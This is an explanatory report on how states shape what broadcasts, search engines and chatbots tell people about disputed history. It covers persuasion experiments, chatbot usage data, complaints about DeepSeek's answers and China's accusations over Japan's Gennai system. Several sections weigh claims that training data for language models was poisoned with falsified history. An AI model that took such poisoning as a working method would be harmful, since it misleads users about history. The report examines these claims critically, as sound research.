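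A simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers showed almost no difference in support for the regime. A comparison based on where people lived, which avoids the problem that viewers choose to watch, showed that West German television increased support. Respondents used a four-point scale to rate their agreement with three statements, including "I am convinced of the Leninist/Marxist worldview". With other characteristics taken into account, the broadcasts raised agreement by 0.19 to 0.26 points. These estimates apply to the roughly 62% of respondents whose viewing depended on whether they could get a signal.

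The method depends on Dresden having been otherwise much like the rest of East Germany. Kern and Hainmueller compared living conditions, pollution, occupations and the results of the 1946 elections, and found nothing that set the district apart. East Germans also moved house very rarely, so people who wanted Western television had not moved out of the district to get it.

Applications to emigrate show the same pattern. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average of the eight districts in the study. East Berlin, which had good reception, came second with 11.8, so television was not the only influence. But within the Dresden district, counties without reception had about twice as many applications as counties with at least some reception.

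Kern and Hainmueller's explanation is that East Germans watched Western television mainly as escapist entertainment, which made a dull life more bearable and the regime easier to tolerate. Access to it increased satisfaction with leisure options by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Another possibility is that news of Western unemployment and crime put viewers off capitalism. Viewers reported slightly less attachment to West Germany, but the difference was not statistically significant.

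East German officials noticed the effect. Local party officials in Weissenberg asked the authorities to let residents keep an illegal satellite dish, writing that people had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country. The officials had a reason to exaggerate because they wanted to keep the dish, but in August 1988 the country's leadership used reports like this one to justify lifting most restrictions on private dishes.

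The survey covered only young people. The regime fell within a year of the survey despite the higher support. The study also measures the net effect of everything on television, so news programmes may have weakened faith in the regime while films and game shows strengthened it by more.

The finding distinguishes access to a foreign account from interest in it. Croats listened to Serbian radio for the songs, and East Germans watched Western channels for fun. In Croatia the politics that came with the entertainment had a visible effect, while in East Germany the entertainment itself seems to have mattered more. A state that puts its version of history on the web faces the same problem with chatbot users, who may be able to get an account of a border war but have no interest in one.

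People's existing opinions influence what they choose to read from abroad. *Information from Abroad*, a survey experiment with 1,200 Chinese internet users, found that people who were more pro-Western and less satisfied with their government were more likely to choose articles that praised foreign countries or criticised China. Reading relatively positive foreign articles about other countries could then improve these readers' opinion of conditions at home, again contrary to what a critic of Beijing would expect from access to foreign media.

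### Chinese state media in 19 countries

The broadcasts in Croatia and East Germany were meant mainly for other audiences. Governments also produce material to win over foreigners, and the largest experiment on such material suggests it can work very well, at least for a few minutes. In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), Daniel Mattingly and colleagues showed people in 19 countries on six continents real messages from the Chinese and American governments' external media.

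In *Chinese State Media Abroad*, Mazzocco (2023) describes the study's design and gives figures from an earlier version of the paper. More than 6,000 people watched two short videos each. One group saw two Chinese videos, another two American ones, a third one of each, and a comparison group saw nature films. In the comparison group, 16% preferred China's political system to the American one, compared with 54% of people who had watched the Chinese videos. The American videos raised the preference for the American system by only 8 percentage points.

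Everyone in the Chinese group saw the videos, so the difference in exposure is 100 points and the persuasion rate is 38 divided by 84, or about 45%. That is roughly ten times the rate for Serbian radio. But the participants watched because researchers had asked them to and answered right afterwards, while the villagers had years of other influences between hearing a broadcast and voting.

The American videos may also look more effective when measured by persuasion rate. If everyone in the comparison group who did not prefer the Chinese system preferred the American one, the American videos could have raised support for the American system by only 16 points. They raised it by 8, which would be a persuasion rate of 50%. Mazzocco likewise suggests that strong initial goodwill towards the United States may explain why its videos changed opinions less. Mattingly and colleagues nonetheless conclude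 that American messages were less persuasive in direct competition, because people who saw one video from each government moved towards China overall. That shift may also be partly because opinions had more room to move towards China.

The Chinese videos succeeded by presenting the Communist Party as competent. Participants rated qualities that included economic growth, leadership and stability, as well as free speech, universal suffrage and changes of government (The Diplomat, 2024). According to the published abstract, the videos strengthened the belief that the party delivers growth, stability and competent leadership.

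Many participants knew little about China. In the comparison group, 43% thought it had a democratic political system and 48% thought its citizens had a right to free speech. Mazzocco reports that people in Africa and Latin America were more likely to prefer the Chinese model than people in Europe and North America, who remained much less favourable to it even after watching the Chinese videos. A foreign government's message seems to have the most influence on people who know little about the subject and have few fixed opinions, as it did in Kyrgyzstan.

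The experiment is about which political system people prefer, and the videos were not tests of historical claims.

### What differs when the source is a search engine or a chatbot

The backlash in Croatia depended on listeners recognising the station as Serbian. They heard Serbian songs and news, and the station's nationality was part of what offended them. Chatbot answers mostly lack such a cue. A Japanese user who reads that the Senkaku Islands have belonged to China since ancient times may be annoyed, but might blame the chatbot or its developer. If the slant lies only in the order of the facts, the user may not react. Laundering could therefore protect a state from the hostility that an open broadcast provokes, as well as hide its role from people who might otherwise discount the message.

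It is less clear how much people discount a foreign source in the first place. In the American debate experiment, labelling a chatbot as Chinese did not make it detectably less persuasive, but the topics had nothing to do with China. The television and radio studies don't answer this either, because audiences in each place knew roughly where the broadcasts came from.

A search engine falls between a broadcaster and a chatbot. Like a chatbot, it looks like a neutral tool and responds to the user's question. But it traditionally returns a list of links with the publishers' names beside them, so someone who searches for a disputed island can see that one result comes from a foreign ministry and open another. A chatbot combines the pages into one answer, so the reader has to check its links, if it gives any, to learn which sentence came from which government.

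Neither the British trial on true and false claims nor NPR's audit found that chatbots did worse than ordinary search engines. But neither tested how a foreign state's account of a war changes people's beliefs when they get it from a chatbot or from a search engine.

Language limited foreign broadcasts much more than it limits chatbots. A chatbot can answer a question in Italian using an English page, so a state no longer needs a broadcast service in Hungarian, for example, to reach Hungarians.

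Broadcasters, by contrast, could reach people who had no interest in politics. A typical Croatian listened to the radio for about 250 minutes a day, and many people in the border region left it on all day, so they heard the news whether or not they wanted to. A chatbot rarely brings up the past unless the user does, so its audience for history may be far smaller.

If 5% of a country's adults asked a chatbot about a particular war, and the same slant in every answer persuaded 4% of those who did not already agree, at most 0.2% of adults would change their minds. That 4% is close to the persuasion rate for Serbian radio. At the 45% rate from the Chinese videos, the maximum would be just over 2%, and the share would fall as people forgot what they had read.

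<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: the research supplied no sources for Chen and Yang's Beijing experiment, Epstein and Robertson's ranking experiments and their replications, the Yandex–Google comparisons, the Brookings study of Xinjiang results, or the audit of Holocaust images. This section therefore leaves them out, and its treatment of search engines is incomplete until someone adds them. -->

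## How many people ask chatbots about politics and history

Surveys and usage logs show how many people use chatbots for news, politics and factual questions. Nobody appears to have counted how many ask about contested history, so any estimate has to start from these broader categories.

### What people say they use chatbots for

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford, has surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States every year since 2024. The table combines figures from its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) with newer ones from *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), an article by a co-author of the latest survey.

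| Used generative AI in the past week | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For anything | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| To get information of any kind | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| To research a topic | – | 15% | 24% |
| To answer factual questions | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| To get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

A survey respondent who had asked a chatbot what happened at Nanjing would probably say they had used it to research a topic or ask a factual question. Both uses are at least twice as common as getting news, so surveys about news understate how many people might read a chatbot's account of the past. But both categories also include questions unrelated to history, such as those about medicines or mortgages.

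The Reuters Institute also surveys news use in many more countries. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in a year, mainly because of growth in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and in southern and eastern Europe. Only 1% of people said AI was their main source of news.

Two surveys seem to disagree about whether more Americans are getting news from chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of American adults in an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. The Reuters Institute's survey, as reported by Press Gazette, found no rise in either the United States or Britain. Both could be right, because most of Pew's increase was among people who answered "sometimes". Someone who asks a chatbot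 about the news once a month could give that answer without counting as a weekly user in the Reuters Institute's survey.

Fewer people use chatbots for politics in particular. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that only 8% of American adults used one for information about the 2026 elections. If so few Americans ask about their own country's elections, the share who ask about islands in the East China Sea in an ordinary year is probably much smaller.

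Many other people read AI answers without opening a chatbot. In Simon's survey, 57% had seen an AI-generated answer or summary in a search engine in the past week. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. Someone who searches Google for the name of a massacre may therefore get an AI-generated account of it without choosing to ask an AI. In NPR's audit, these summaries debunked false stories less often than chatbots did.

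### What the logs show

Chat logs record what people typed, so they don't depend on memory. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used language models to classify 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025, most of them from WildChat. Political content appeared in 3.9% of all the conversations and 3.3% of those in WildChat. The rate was 18.7% among conversations that users had made public through a link, presumably because people share the ones they find interesting.

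These figures are probably too high for most purposes. Zu counts a complaint to a public agency as political, and in a check against human coders, 23% of the messages the model labelled political were not. None of the three collections is a representative sample of chatbot users.

About 65% of the political messages asked for information or an explanation, while 9% gave an opinion or an argument. Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot therefore ask the kind of question that produces a default answer.

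The political share of WildChat conversations also varied by region, from 2.3% in North America to 5.8% in sub-Saharan Africa, with 4.0% in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. It was somewhat higher in authoritarian countries (4.0%) than in democracies (3.1%). Zu suggests that people may turn to chatbots where other information is scarce, censored or distrusted, though people who reach a chatbot in such places may also be unusually interested in politics.

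The logs fit the surveys reasonably well. A person who has ten conversations a week, 3.3% of them political, would discuss politics with a chatbot about once every three weeks, so it is not surprising that few people report doing so weekly. Surveys and logs can still rank uses differently because surveys count people and logs count messages. Getting information is the most common use in the six-country survey, but *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that it made up only 21.3% of the 1.58 million messages in OpenAI's 2025 study, behind practical guidance and writing.

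### Trust and opened links

Simon reports that 75% of people who asked chatbots factual questions trusted the answers, as did 72% of those who used AI for news. In the wider survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of everyone else and 20% of the public overall. People who distrust chatbots tend to avoid them, which partly explains the high figures among users.

However, people use AI more for convenience than because they trust it. When Simon and colleagues asked why people use AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. According to Haner, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots notice inaccurate information at least sometimes. Users are less likely to notice a sanitised account of an event they know nothing about.

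Readers can discover that an answer relies on a foreign ministry by opening its links, but surveys and logs differ widely on how often people do this. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% used chatbots for news, so more than four in ten of these users said they do this.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses records of web browsing on American desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. Users clicked through to an outside site from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Nearly three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never clicked through from it during those ten months.

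This does not prove that people exaggerate in surveys. The survey asked about news, while most ChatGPT sessions are about other things, and many involve no web search and so give users no links to click. The records are also older and cover only one country. A proper check would compare people's survey answers with their own browsing.

Still, the low click rate matters for contested history. Households in the study made fewer conventional searches some months after they began using ChatGPT regularly, although ChatGPT may not have caused the decline. NPR found that chatbots and search engines cited state media at about the same rate. If people switch from search engines to chatbots, they may encounter state sources as often as before but open them less, giving them fewer chances to see who published them. ChatGPT sessions that took place while people were browsing reference sites were among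 the least likely to lead to a click, and these are probably the closest match to looking up a historical event.

### Whose chatbots people use abroad

For most people outside the United States and China, a foreign-made chatbot is an American one. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of its active users write mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. In 2025 ChatGPT was the most widely used system in all six countries the Reuters Institute surveyed, including France, which has its own developer, Mistral. The runners-up were usually Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot, which are also American.

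A slant in ChatGPT towards Washington's account of the 1953 coup in Iran would therefore reach far more people than an equally strong slant in DeepSeek towards Beijing's account of Taiwan. However, few auditors have looked for an American slant.

An American chatbot can also pass on another government's account. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of ChatGPT users between July 2023 and June 2026. These are the main languages of countries with little press freedom, where Waight and colleagues would expect answers in the national language to favour the government. Most readers of such answers live under that government, so much of this influence would be domestic even though the company is foreign.

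In the summer of 2025, only 20% of respondents in the six countries had heard of DeepSeek, far fewer than had heard of ChatGPT. Distrust of DeepSeek exceeded trust by four percentage points, though Argentina was an exception, with slightly more trust than distrust. These figures measure awareness and trust, not use, and they leave out most of Asia and all of Africa.

Surveys that ask about brands also miss people who use a Chinese model under another name. A Malaysian who consults NurAI, or an employee in Tokyo whose company has installed Abeja's model, may not know that the underlying model is Chinese and would not mention DeepSeek or Qwen to a pollster. Counting downloads would not solve this, because one download can serve one hobbyist or a million customers. Chinese models therefore reach more people abroad than Chinese apps do, but how many more is unknown.

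### An illustration of the effect on a population

The average shift in a country's opinion is the share of adults who ask about an event multiplied by the average shift among those who ask. Several inputs to the following calculation are guesses, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast.

Suppose half of adults use a chatbot regularly and each has 500 conversations a year. If 3.3% of those are political, that is about eight political conversations a year per adult, averaged over all adults. If between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of these concern a particular contested event, and each comes from a different person, then between 0.8% and 8% of adults ask about the event in a year.

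The low estimate assumes a shift of 2.5 points per answer on a 0–100 scale, which is the difference between GPT-4o's default history summaries and Wikipedia. The high estimate assumes 7 points, which is how far a short message written to persuade moved British readers.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who ask within a year | 0.8% | 8% |
| Shift per answer, out of 100 | 2.5 points | 7 points |
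| Average shift across all adults | 0.02 points | 0.56 points |

The high result is 28 times the low one, and most of the difference comes from not knowing how many people ask. Even the low result could be too high, because the calculation assumes that every answer carries the same slant. If only one answer in five did, both results would fall by four-fifths. The shift could also be zero, as it seemed to be when uninstructed chatbots discussed policy with American voters. But the calculation leaves out AI summaries in search engines, and including them would raise the share of people exposed.

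The effect fades over time. If everyone asked in the same week, perhaps around an anniversary, and 40% of the shift remained after a month, the high result would fall from 0.56 to about 0.22 points. If 14% remained after five to ten months, as in the longest follow-up, it would fall to about 0.08 points.

Repetition works in the other direction for an individual. If a student asks about the same war once a month for a year, then just after the twelfth answer the latest shift is intact, the previous one is at 40% of its original size, and the ten older ones are at roughly 14% each. The total is 2.8 times the effect of one answer, or 7 to 20 points. That is probably too high, because hearing the same account for the twelfth time is unlikely to move anyone as much as hearing it for the first. Repetition also affects the population average less than this suggests, because if the total number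 of questions stays the same and some people ask twelve times, fewer people ask at all.

The calculation would give the same average whether the askers used one chatbot or many with identical slants. Different newspapers and books slant in different directions, so some of their effects cancel out. A million people who put the same question to the same chatbot in the same language may all get a similar slant, which would not cancel out. They are also less likely to correct one another when they discuss the subject. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), an experiment on a news site, found that readers who received AI answers to their searches scored about 50% higher than other readers on a measure of shared information consumption per minute. Shared reading is good for public debate when the answers are accurate, but it also spreads any slant more evenly.

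### Where a small average could matter

An average across all adults can be misleading for an obscure topic, because most adults have no opinion about it. Suppose that 0.8% of Poles ask a chatbot about the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands in a year, and only 4% have any view on who owns them. Those who asked could then make up a fifth of everyone with a view. Some of them might be journalists, teachers or officials, who would pass the chatbot's account on to others.

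The national average is also a poor guide to chatbot use among young people. In 2025, 59% of people aged 18 to 24 in the six countries used generative AI every week, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over. Among American teenagers, 64% use chatbots and nearly a third do so daily, according to a survey cited in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). These figures don't show how many use them for history homework. But if a teacher sets an essay on an unfamiliar war and the whole class consults the same chatbot, the average shift in that class is the full 2.5 to 7 points until the effect fades.

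The effect should be weaker where schools and families have already taught people a firm account, as they have about Japanese rule in Korea and China. A foreign account can provoke a backlash in such places, as Serbian radio did in Croatia. People who believe they already know what happened also have less reason to ask a chatbot.

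## Governments that have complained about chatbots and history

Japan and South Korea complained about DeepSeek within weeks of the release of its R1 model. In 2026 China accused Japanese nationalists, and the Japanese government itself, of using AI to whitewash Japan's wartime aggression. All three governments are parties to the disputes they complained about, so their accusations need evidence that outsiders can check.

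### Japan and South Korea on DeepSeek

On 31 January 2025 Itsunori Onodera, a former defence minister and the policy chief of Japan's ruling party, told the Budget Committee of the lower house of Japan's parliament that the chatbot DeepSeek had called the Senkaku Islands China's inherent territory according to history and international law, Kyodo reports. Asked the same question, ChatGPT described Japan's sovereignty as internationally established, added that Japan controls the islands, and concluded that they can be considered Japanese, according to Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Followed by Japan Issues Deepfake Warning*. Onodera called DeepSeek dangerous and said that people should stop downloading it.

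Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba agreed there was a risk. He replied that if someone trains an AI on arbitrarily or intentionally chosen information, "it will be spread globally at a surprising speed". He promised a basic plan for the safe development and use of AI.

The complaint is believable because DeepSeek's reported answer follows Beijing's official position, and Abeja's Qwen-based Japanese model later gave a similar answer. But Onodera's evidence was a single answer. Neither news report gives the full question, the version of the chatbot or the number of tries, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. Ishiba's reply implied that selective training data was the cause, but one answer isn't enough to show that.

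Like DeepSeek, ChatGPT took a side in an open dispute. It said Japan's sovereignty over the islands is internationally established, which ignores the claims of China and Taiwan. According to Kyodo, Japan's position is that the islands are its inherent territory, based on history and international law, and DeepSeek made the same claim for China. A Chinese legislator could have used ChatGPT's answer to make the same complaint about an American company.

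Japan first warned its officials about DeepSeek the day after Onodera spoke, because of concerns about personal data. Digital Minister Masaaki Taira advised public officials to avoid the chatbot, or use it cautiously, until the government had settled those concerns. The warning is therefore not evidence that the government had investigated DeepSeek's answers about history.

In February 2025, South Korea's National Intelligence Service complained about DeepSeek, partly because its answers varied by language. The agency reported that the chatbot called kimchi Korean when asked in Korean, but said it came from China when asked in Chinese. The agency also asked about the Northeast Project, a Chinese state research programme that treated ancient kingdoms such as Goguryeo as part of China's history. In Korean, the chatbot acknowledged that interpretations differ, while in Chinese and English it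 described the project as legitimate.

This comparison is better evidence than a single answer, but a handful of examples cannot show whether the language or the wording of the questions caused the answers to differ. Koreans who use DeepSeek in Korean would also see the answers their own government prefers. The English answers matter more for influence abroad because they reach people who may never have heard of Goguryeo.

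### How China's accusation grew

China's complaints of 2026 combine three claims:

- Japanese nationalists pay people to make false videos with AI.
- Japanese nationalists have put falsified history into the training data of leading international models.
- Gennai, an AI system for Japanese civil servants, leaves out the records of Japan's aggression.

Each claim needs its own evidence, but Chinese officials and state media increasingly present them as parts of one operation.

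The accusation about training data began as a warning from the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, about what might happen. Global Times' *Japanese right-wingers use AI to whitewash aggression against China* (2026) summarises the ministry's commentary on the videos, published on 26 July. The ministry said that false videos made abroad could flow back into China, and that Chinese models trained on them might absorb the views of Japanese nationalists. It did not allege that this had happened, and its concern was what people in China would read.

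By autumn, a hypothetical about Chinese models had become an allegation about models used around the world. On 9 October the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that "poisoning" data with new technology was Japanese right-wing forces' latest method of distorting the history of the war. Feng (2026), in *Beijing condemns Tokyo's use of AI to whitewash war crimes*, presents her remarks as a response to reports that nationalists were feeding adulterated data to mainstream models, but does not identify the source of those reports. Three weeks later, China Military Online's *Beware of "data poisoning" by Japanese right-wing forces* (2026) also relied on unnamed "media reports".

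### The videos Asahi Shimbun found

The claim about paid videos has the most support. In December 2025 the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun reported that one client had placed at least 14 advertisements on CrowdWorks, a freelancing site, over about a year. They asked for help with videos that criticised China or praised Japan, and required applicants to love Japan and dislike China. According to Asia Times, 31 people got contracts, paying 1,500 to 5,000 yen for a script and 2,000 to 7,000 yen for editing. CrowdWorks removed the listing on 3 December.

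A Tokyo video company confirmed part of this when it admitted to the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun that it had published a video with false content. The company said that YouTube is for entertainment and need not be completely accurate (Yasuda and Hamada, 2026, *Videos plagiarised, reposted with false subtitles claiming Japan's 'Ryukyu belongs to China'*).

However, these videos were mostly about the present. In typical plots, Chinese people behaved badly and suffered for it, or foreigners admired Japanese trains. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described Asahi's findings in the same way in April. Asia Business Daily's *'Efficient Money-Making' Among Strangers... AI-Driven Anti-Chinese Content Spreads in Japan* summarises a further Asahi article, published on 8 May, about a business that earns advertising money from elderly viewers. A former editor of the videos told Asahi that he had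 no particular ideology and had taken the job lightly. None of these accounts mentions the Nanjing massacre or the training of language models.

The Ministry of State Security nevertheless credits Asahi with revealing the mass production of videos that deny the massacre. In the ministry's version, a 30-second video that distorts the history of Japan's invasion earns 5,000 yen, plus a bonus of 1,000 yen per 1,000 views. Asahi may have published another article that supports this, but the Global Times summary gives no date or headline for it. Feng's October article in Global Times again describes Asahi's December report as about videos that criticised China and praised Japan, with no mention of the war.

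The ministry also implies that the Japanese government pays for the campaign. It cites more than 56 billion yen that Japan's foreign ministry has budgeted since 2015 for strategic communication abroad. Global Times converts this to $3.43 billion, but at the exchange rate People's Daily used in October it would be about $355 million, so at least one of the figures is wrong by a factor of about ten. A budget for promoting Japan's views abroad does not show that officials paid for videos on CrowdWorks. Asia Times reported that nobody had yet established who was behind the advertisements.

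False videos about territory also circulate on the other side. Yasuda and Hamada describe clips of Japanese women with added Chinese subtitles claiming that Okinawa belongs to China. An account based in China posted about 15 of them. NewsGuard found more than 100 videos that misused footage of one Japanese influencer in this way, with a million likes in total. These videos are evidence about chatbots only if someone finds the claims in training data, search results or chatbot answers.

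### Falsified history in foreign models

The most serious accusation is that leading international chatbots already give distorted answers in Japanese about the war. In *Japan's use of AI to distort history demands global vigilance* (People's Daily, 2026), Wu Xian of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences says they call the fighting near Beijing in July 1937 a "Sino-Japanese military conflict" and the Nanjing massacre the "fall of Nanjing", and describe the invasion of South-East Asia as an interest in the region's resources.

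Wu does not name a chatbot, quote a full answer, or give the question or the date, so readers cannot check the examples. The phrases alone do not show whether the answers were sanitised. "The fall of Nanjing" is a common name for the Japanese army's capture of the city in December 1937, and an answer can use it accurately if it also describes the massacre of civilians and prisoners. Similarly, Japan did want South-East Asia's oil and rubber, so an answer that gave this motive would be a problem only if it did not mention the invasion.

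A commentary on the Chinese news portal ifeng, *起底日本右翼的“数据投毒”阴谋* (2026), gives a more specific account of how falsified material got into the models. It claims that nationalists secretly added several thousand forged items to LAION-5B and other open datasets. These allegedly included altered photographs, invented testimony from veterans and fake academic papers. The commentary cites no investigation and identifies none of the items.

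LAION-5B is also an odd choice for this purpose. It is a huge collection of links to captioned images, which developers have used mainly to train image generators. Altered photographs could in principle end up in it, but it is poorly suited to planting forged testimony and academic papers meant to train a chatbot. Because the dataset is open, anyone who discovered the forgeries could publish the links, and other researchers could check them within days.

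The general idea is plausible. Waight and colleagues showed that scripted Chinese news can shift a model's answers, and enough text denying the massacre could presumably do the same. Books and websites denying or minimising the massacre have circulated in Japan for decades, so a model could also pick up their arguments without anyone planting them.

Kim and Kim found little sign of a general slant towards Japan in answers in Japanese, but they did not ask about Nanjing. Historians auditing answers about Nanjing would check whether each one reports the killings and rapes and identifies who committed them. If the answers in Japanese were worse than those in other languages, researchers would still have to search Japanese training data to learn whether the cause was a recent campaign, older books and websites, or something else.

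### Gennai and the year 1947

Gennai is the best publicly documented part of the accusation. Japan's Digital Agency built it as a set of AI tools for civil servants, including tools for translation, summaries and searches of parliamentary records. The agency's *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), an overview from May, lists about 180,000 intended users, of whom about 100,000 already had access. The system runs on a closed government network, Digital Today reports, so members of the public in Japan or abroad cannot ask it about Nanjing.

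Gennai's chat function ran on existing American models that spring, three versions of Anthropic's Claude and one model from Amazon. The agency is also assembling documents for Gennai to search. A diagram in the overview separates these documents from the websites, books and news articles that developers use to train language models. The documents therefore affect Gennai through retrieval, and leaving out a record from 1937 does not remove what Claude learned about that year in pretraining.

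China Military Online's *Japan's dangerous attempt to use AI to whitewash crimes of aggression* (2026) makes the accusation most fully. It correctly describes a retrieval database, though it also calls the system "poisoned". Its central argument is reasonable. If Gennai mostly retrieves the Japanese government's own documents, its answers may follow the government's current positions too closely. Other claims in the article are less consistent with the Japanese documents about the system.

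| Chinese claim | What the Japanese documents and dates show |
|---|---|
| Japan spent 4.4 billion yen on Gennai | The sum covers a wider programme, including staff support, datasets, new applications and publicity videos |
| The collection of official records begins in May 1947 | This is true of the official gazette; the documents give no such limit for Diet records or white papers |
| The start date excludes the judgment of the Tokyo war crimes trials | The tribunal gave its judgment in November 1948, after the start date |
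| Exporting Gennai would spread its historical bias | The version that the agency publishes for others to use omits the government dataset |

Japan's government announces laws and official notices in the gazette. The agency bought the issues from 3 May 1947, the day the present constitution took effect, to February 2027. Early Chinese articles described this accurately. *历史不容篡改！日本给AI“投毒”大错特错* (Gong, 2026) gives the May 1947 start date for the gazette and lists cabinet decisions and Diet records separately. But by late October, Wu was writing in People's Daily that the government had intentionally limited data collection to documents from after May 1947.

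The Digital Agency's documents do not explain why the gazette issues it bought start on 3 May 1947. Earlier issues exist, since the gazette has been published since 1883, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. The date does not quite match the start of the present Diet's records either, because the first Diet under the new constitution met on 20 May 1947. A more likely reason is that the National Printing Bureau, which sold the agency the issues, already runs a gazette search service that starts on 3 May, so the agency may have bought what was available in digital form. Civil servants also mostly need laws made under the current constitution. Someone may still have considered the war when choosing the date, but People's Daily Online's *日本はガバメントAIに何を入力したのか* (2026), which calls the date a deliberate "algorithmic" cut, offers no document or witness to show this.

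Records that start in 1947 also contain plenty of material about the war, because Diet members have argued about it ever since. In 1995 Prime Minister Tomiichi Murayama apologised for Japan's colonial rule and aggression, and later governments have made statements that China and South Korea consider evasive. The start date doesn't determine whether a system that searches these records retrieves the apology, the later statements or both.

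The application most likely to matter here drafts ministers' answers to questions in the Diet. It uses past government answers and parliamentary minutes, and has a "political judgment" mode, according to Jiji Press's *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers* (2026). A draft about the Senkaku Islands will presumably repeat the government's position that they are Japanese. Ministers' answers are supposed to give that position, and officials wrote such answers long before they had AI. The slant would be more troubling if officials also used Gennai as their only source for background research on what happened in the war.

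Chinese commentators expect drafts written with Gennai to spread further. Once a minister delivers an answer, it enters the public record, where a web crawler can collect it for another model's training data. This is possible, since in May 2026 the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, delivered an answer that staff had drafted with Gennai and then checked. Such an answer adds a new slant to the web only if it differs from what officials would have written themselves. Gennai might make official language more uniform, and uniform language could be easier for models to memorise, but nobody has measured this.

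The agency's contracts prevent model suppliers from training on civil servants' prompts or the answers they receive, according to its September presentation, *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026). Text from Gennai therefore cannot reach other models directly through this training, though it could still reach them through published documents. The presentation also describes plans to compare models for bias towards particular values, but does not mention the Chinese accusations.

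Gong also objects that the agency wants to use Japanese models that respect Japan's culture and values, and takes this as evidence of a plan to build a political position into the technology. The phrase could refer to polite forms of address or to the government's view of the war. If a Chinese regulator used the same words, outsiders would want to know how developers interpreted them, and it is fair to ask the same in Japan. Outsiders cannot find out by asking Gennai, because it is closed to the public, but the agency could publish Gennai's answers to a set of questions about the war.

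### How an accusation becomes a source

Many of the Chinese articles have the same origin, so they amount to less evidence than their number suggests. Wu's article appeared in English in People's Daily on 29 October, in Japanese on the paper's website on 1 December, and in another English translation in China Military Online's *Stay vigilant against Japan's new digital and AI-driven "whitewashing" tactics* (2026) two days later. Wu's colleagues at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote two other commentaries, on "data poisoning" and on Gennai. Russian state media also carried the accusation. Sputnik's *Japanese Right-Wing Forces Use AI to Whitewash War Crimes* (2026) relays a Chinese foreign ministry statement that nationalists were using AI to filter historical archives.

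The accusation also appeared on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that includes Japan. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news of harm from AI and uses AI to write summaries. In July 2026 the monitor added an entry titled *Japanese Right-Wing Groups Use AI to Falsify Historical Videos Targeting China*. The entry presents as fact that Japanese groups mass-produced videos denying the Nanjing massacre, with funding from "significant government budgets". It classifies the case as an incident in which harm has occurred, on the grounds that "the article explicitly states" what happened.

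The entry is labelled as AI-generated and carries a notice that it should not be reported as the OECD's official view. A careful reader would see both, but a chatbot that retrieved the page might drop them and cite the OECD for a claim that closely matches the Ministry of State Security's. This would be a form of laundering, even if nobody at the ministry or the OECD intended it.

China's complaints about poisoned data could therefore influence chatbots, because the complaints are free to read, repetitive and available in several languages. Few other publications have written about Gennai and wartime history, so a chatbot that searches for both may find mainly the accusers' pages. An auditor could check this by asking chatbots whether Japan has poisoned AI with false history and recording which sources they cite.

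### What a complaint can establish

A complaint can show that a chatbot gave a particular answer. Others can try to reproduce the answer if officials publish it in full, along with the question, the language, the date and the version of the chatbot. As far as the public accounts show, none of the complaints described here came with all of these details. South Korea's comparison came closest, and the Chinese claims about answers in Japanese gave the fewest.

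Even a well-documented answer does not show how common such answers are, because governments choose their examples. They also rarely object to answers that favour them. Onodera did not warn the Diet about ChatGPT's support for Japan's claim, and the Chinese commentaries on Gennai do not discuss what DeepSeek leaves out about Tiananmen Square. A list of complaints would therefore misrepresent which chatbots are slanted. It would often include chatbots whose answers offend a government with an active foreign ministry, but might omit those that neglect the Sámi, who have no state.

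Complaints are even weaker evidence of why a chatbot gave a particular answer. Onodera's example could reflect Chinese law, Chinese newspapers or DeepSeek's own choices. An intelligence agency might have evidence of deliberate seeding and be unwilling to release it, but outsiders cannot tell whether such evidence exists.

None of these governments presented evidence that a chatbot's answer had changed anyone's beliefs. The complaints may affect opinion more than the answers did. A Japanese voter who has never used DeepSeek can learn from the news that it calls the Senkaku Islands Chinese, and may then distrust it on everything else. That distrust could protect the voter from a slanted answer about the islands, but it could also lead the voter to dismiss an accurate answer about Nanjing because it came from a Chinese chatbot.

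## What governments and companies have done

Many governments restricted DeepSeek mostly because of data security concerns, although its answers about the Senkaku Islands and Korean history drew complaints in the same weeks. Other measures address what chatbots say. A national model is trained on different text, sanctions limit which pages a chatbot may pass on, and a company's published rules shape the default answer.

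### Bans on official devices

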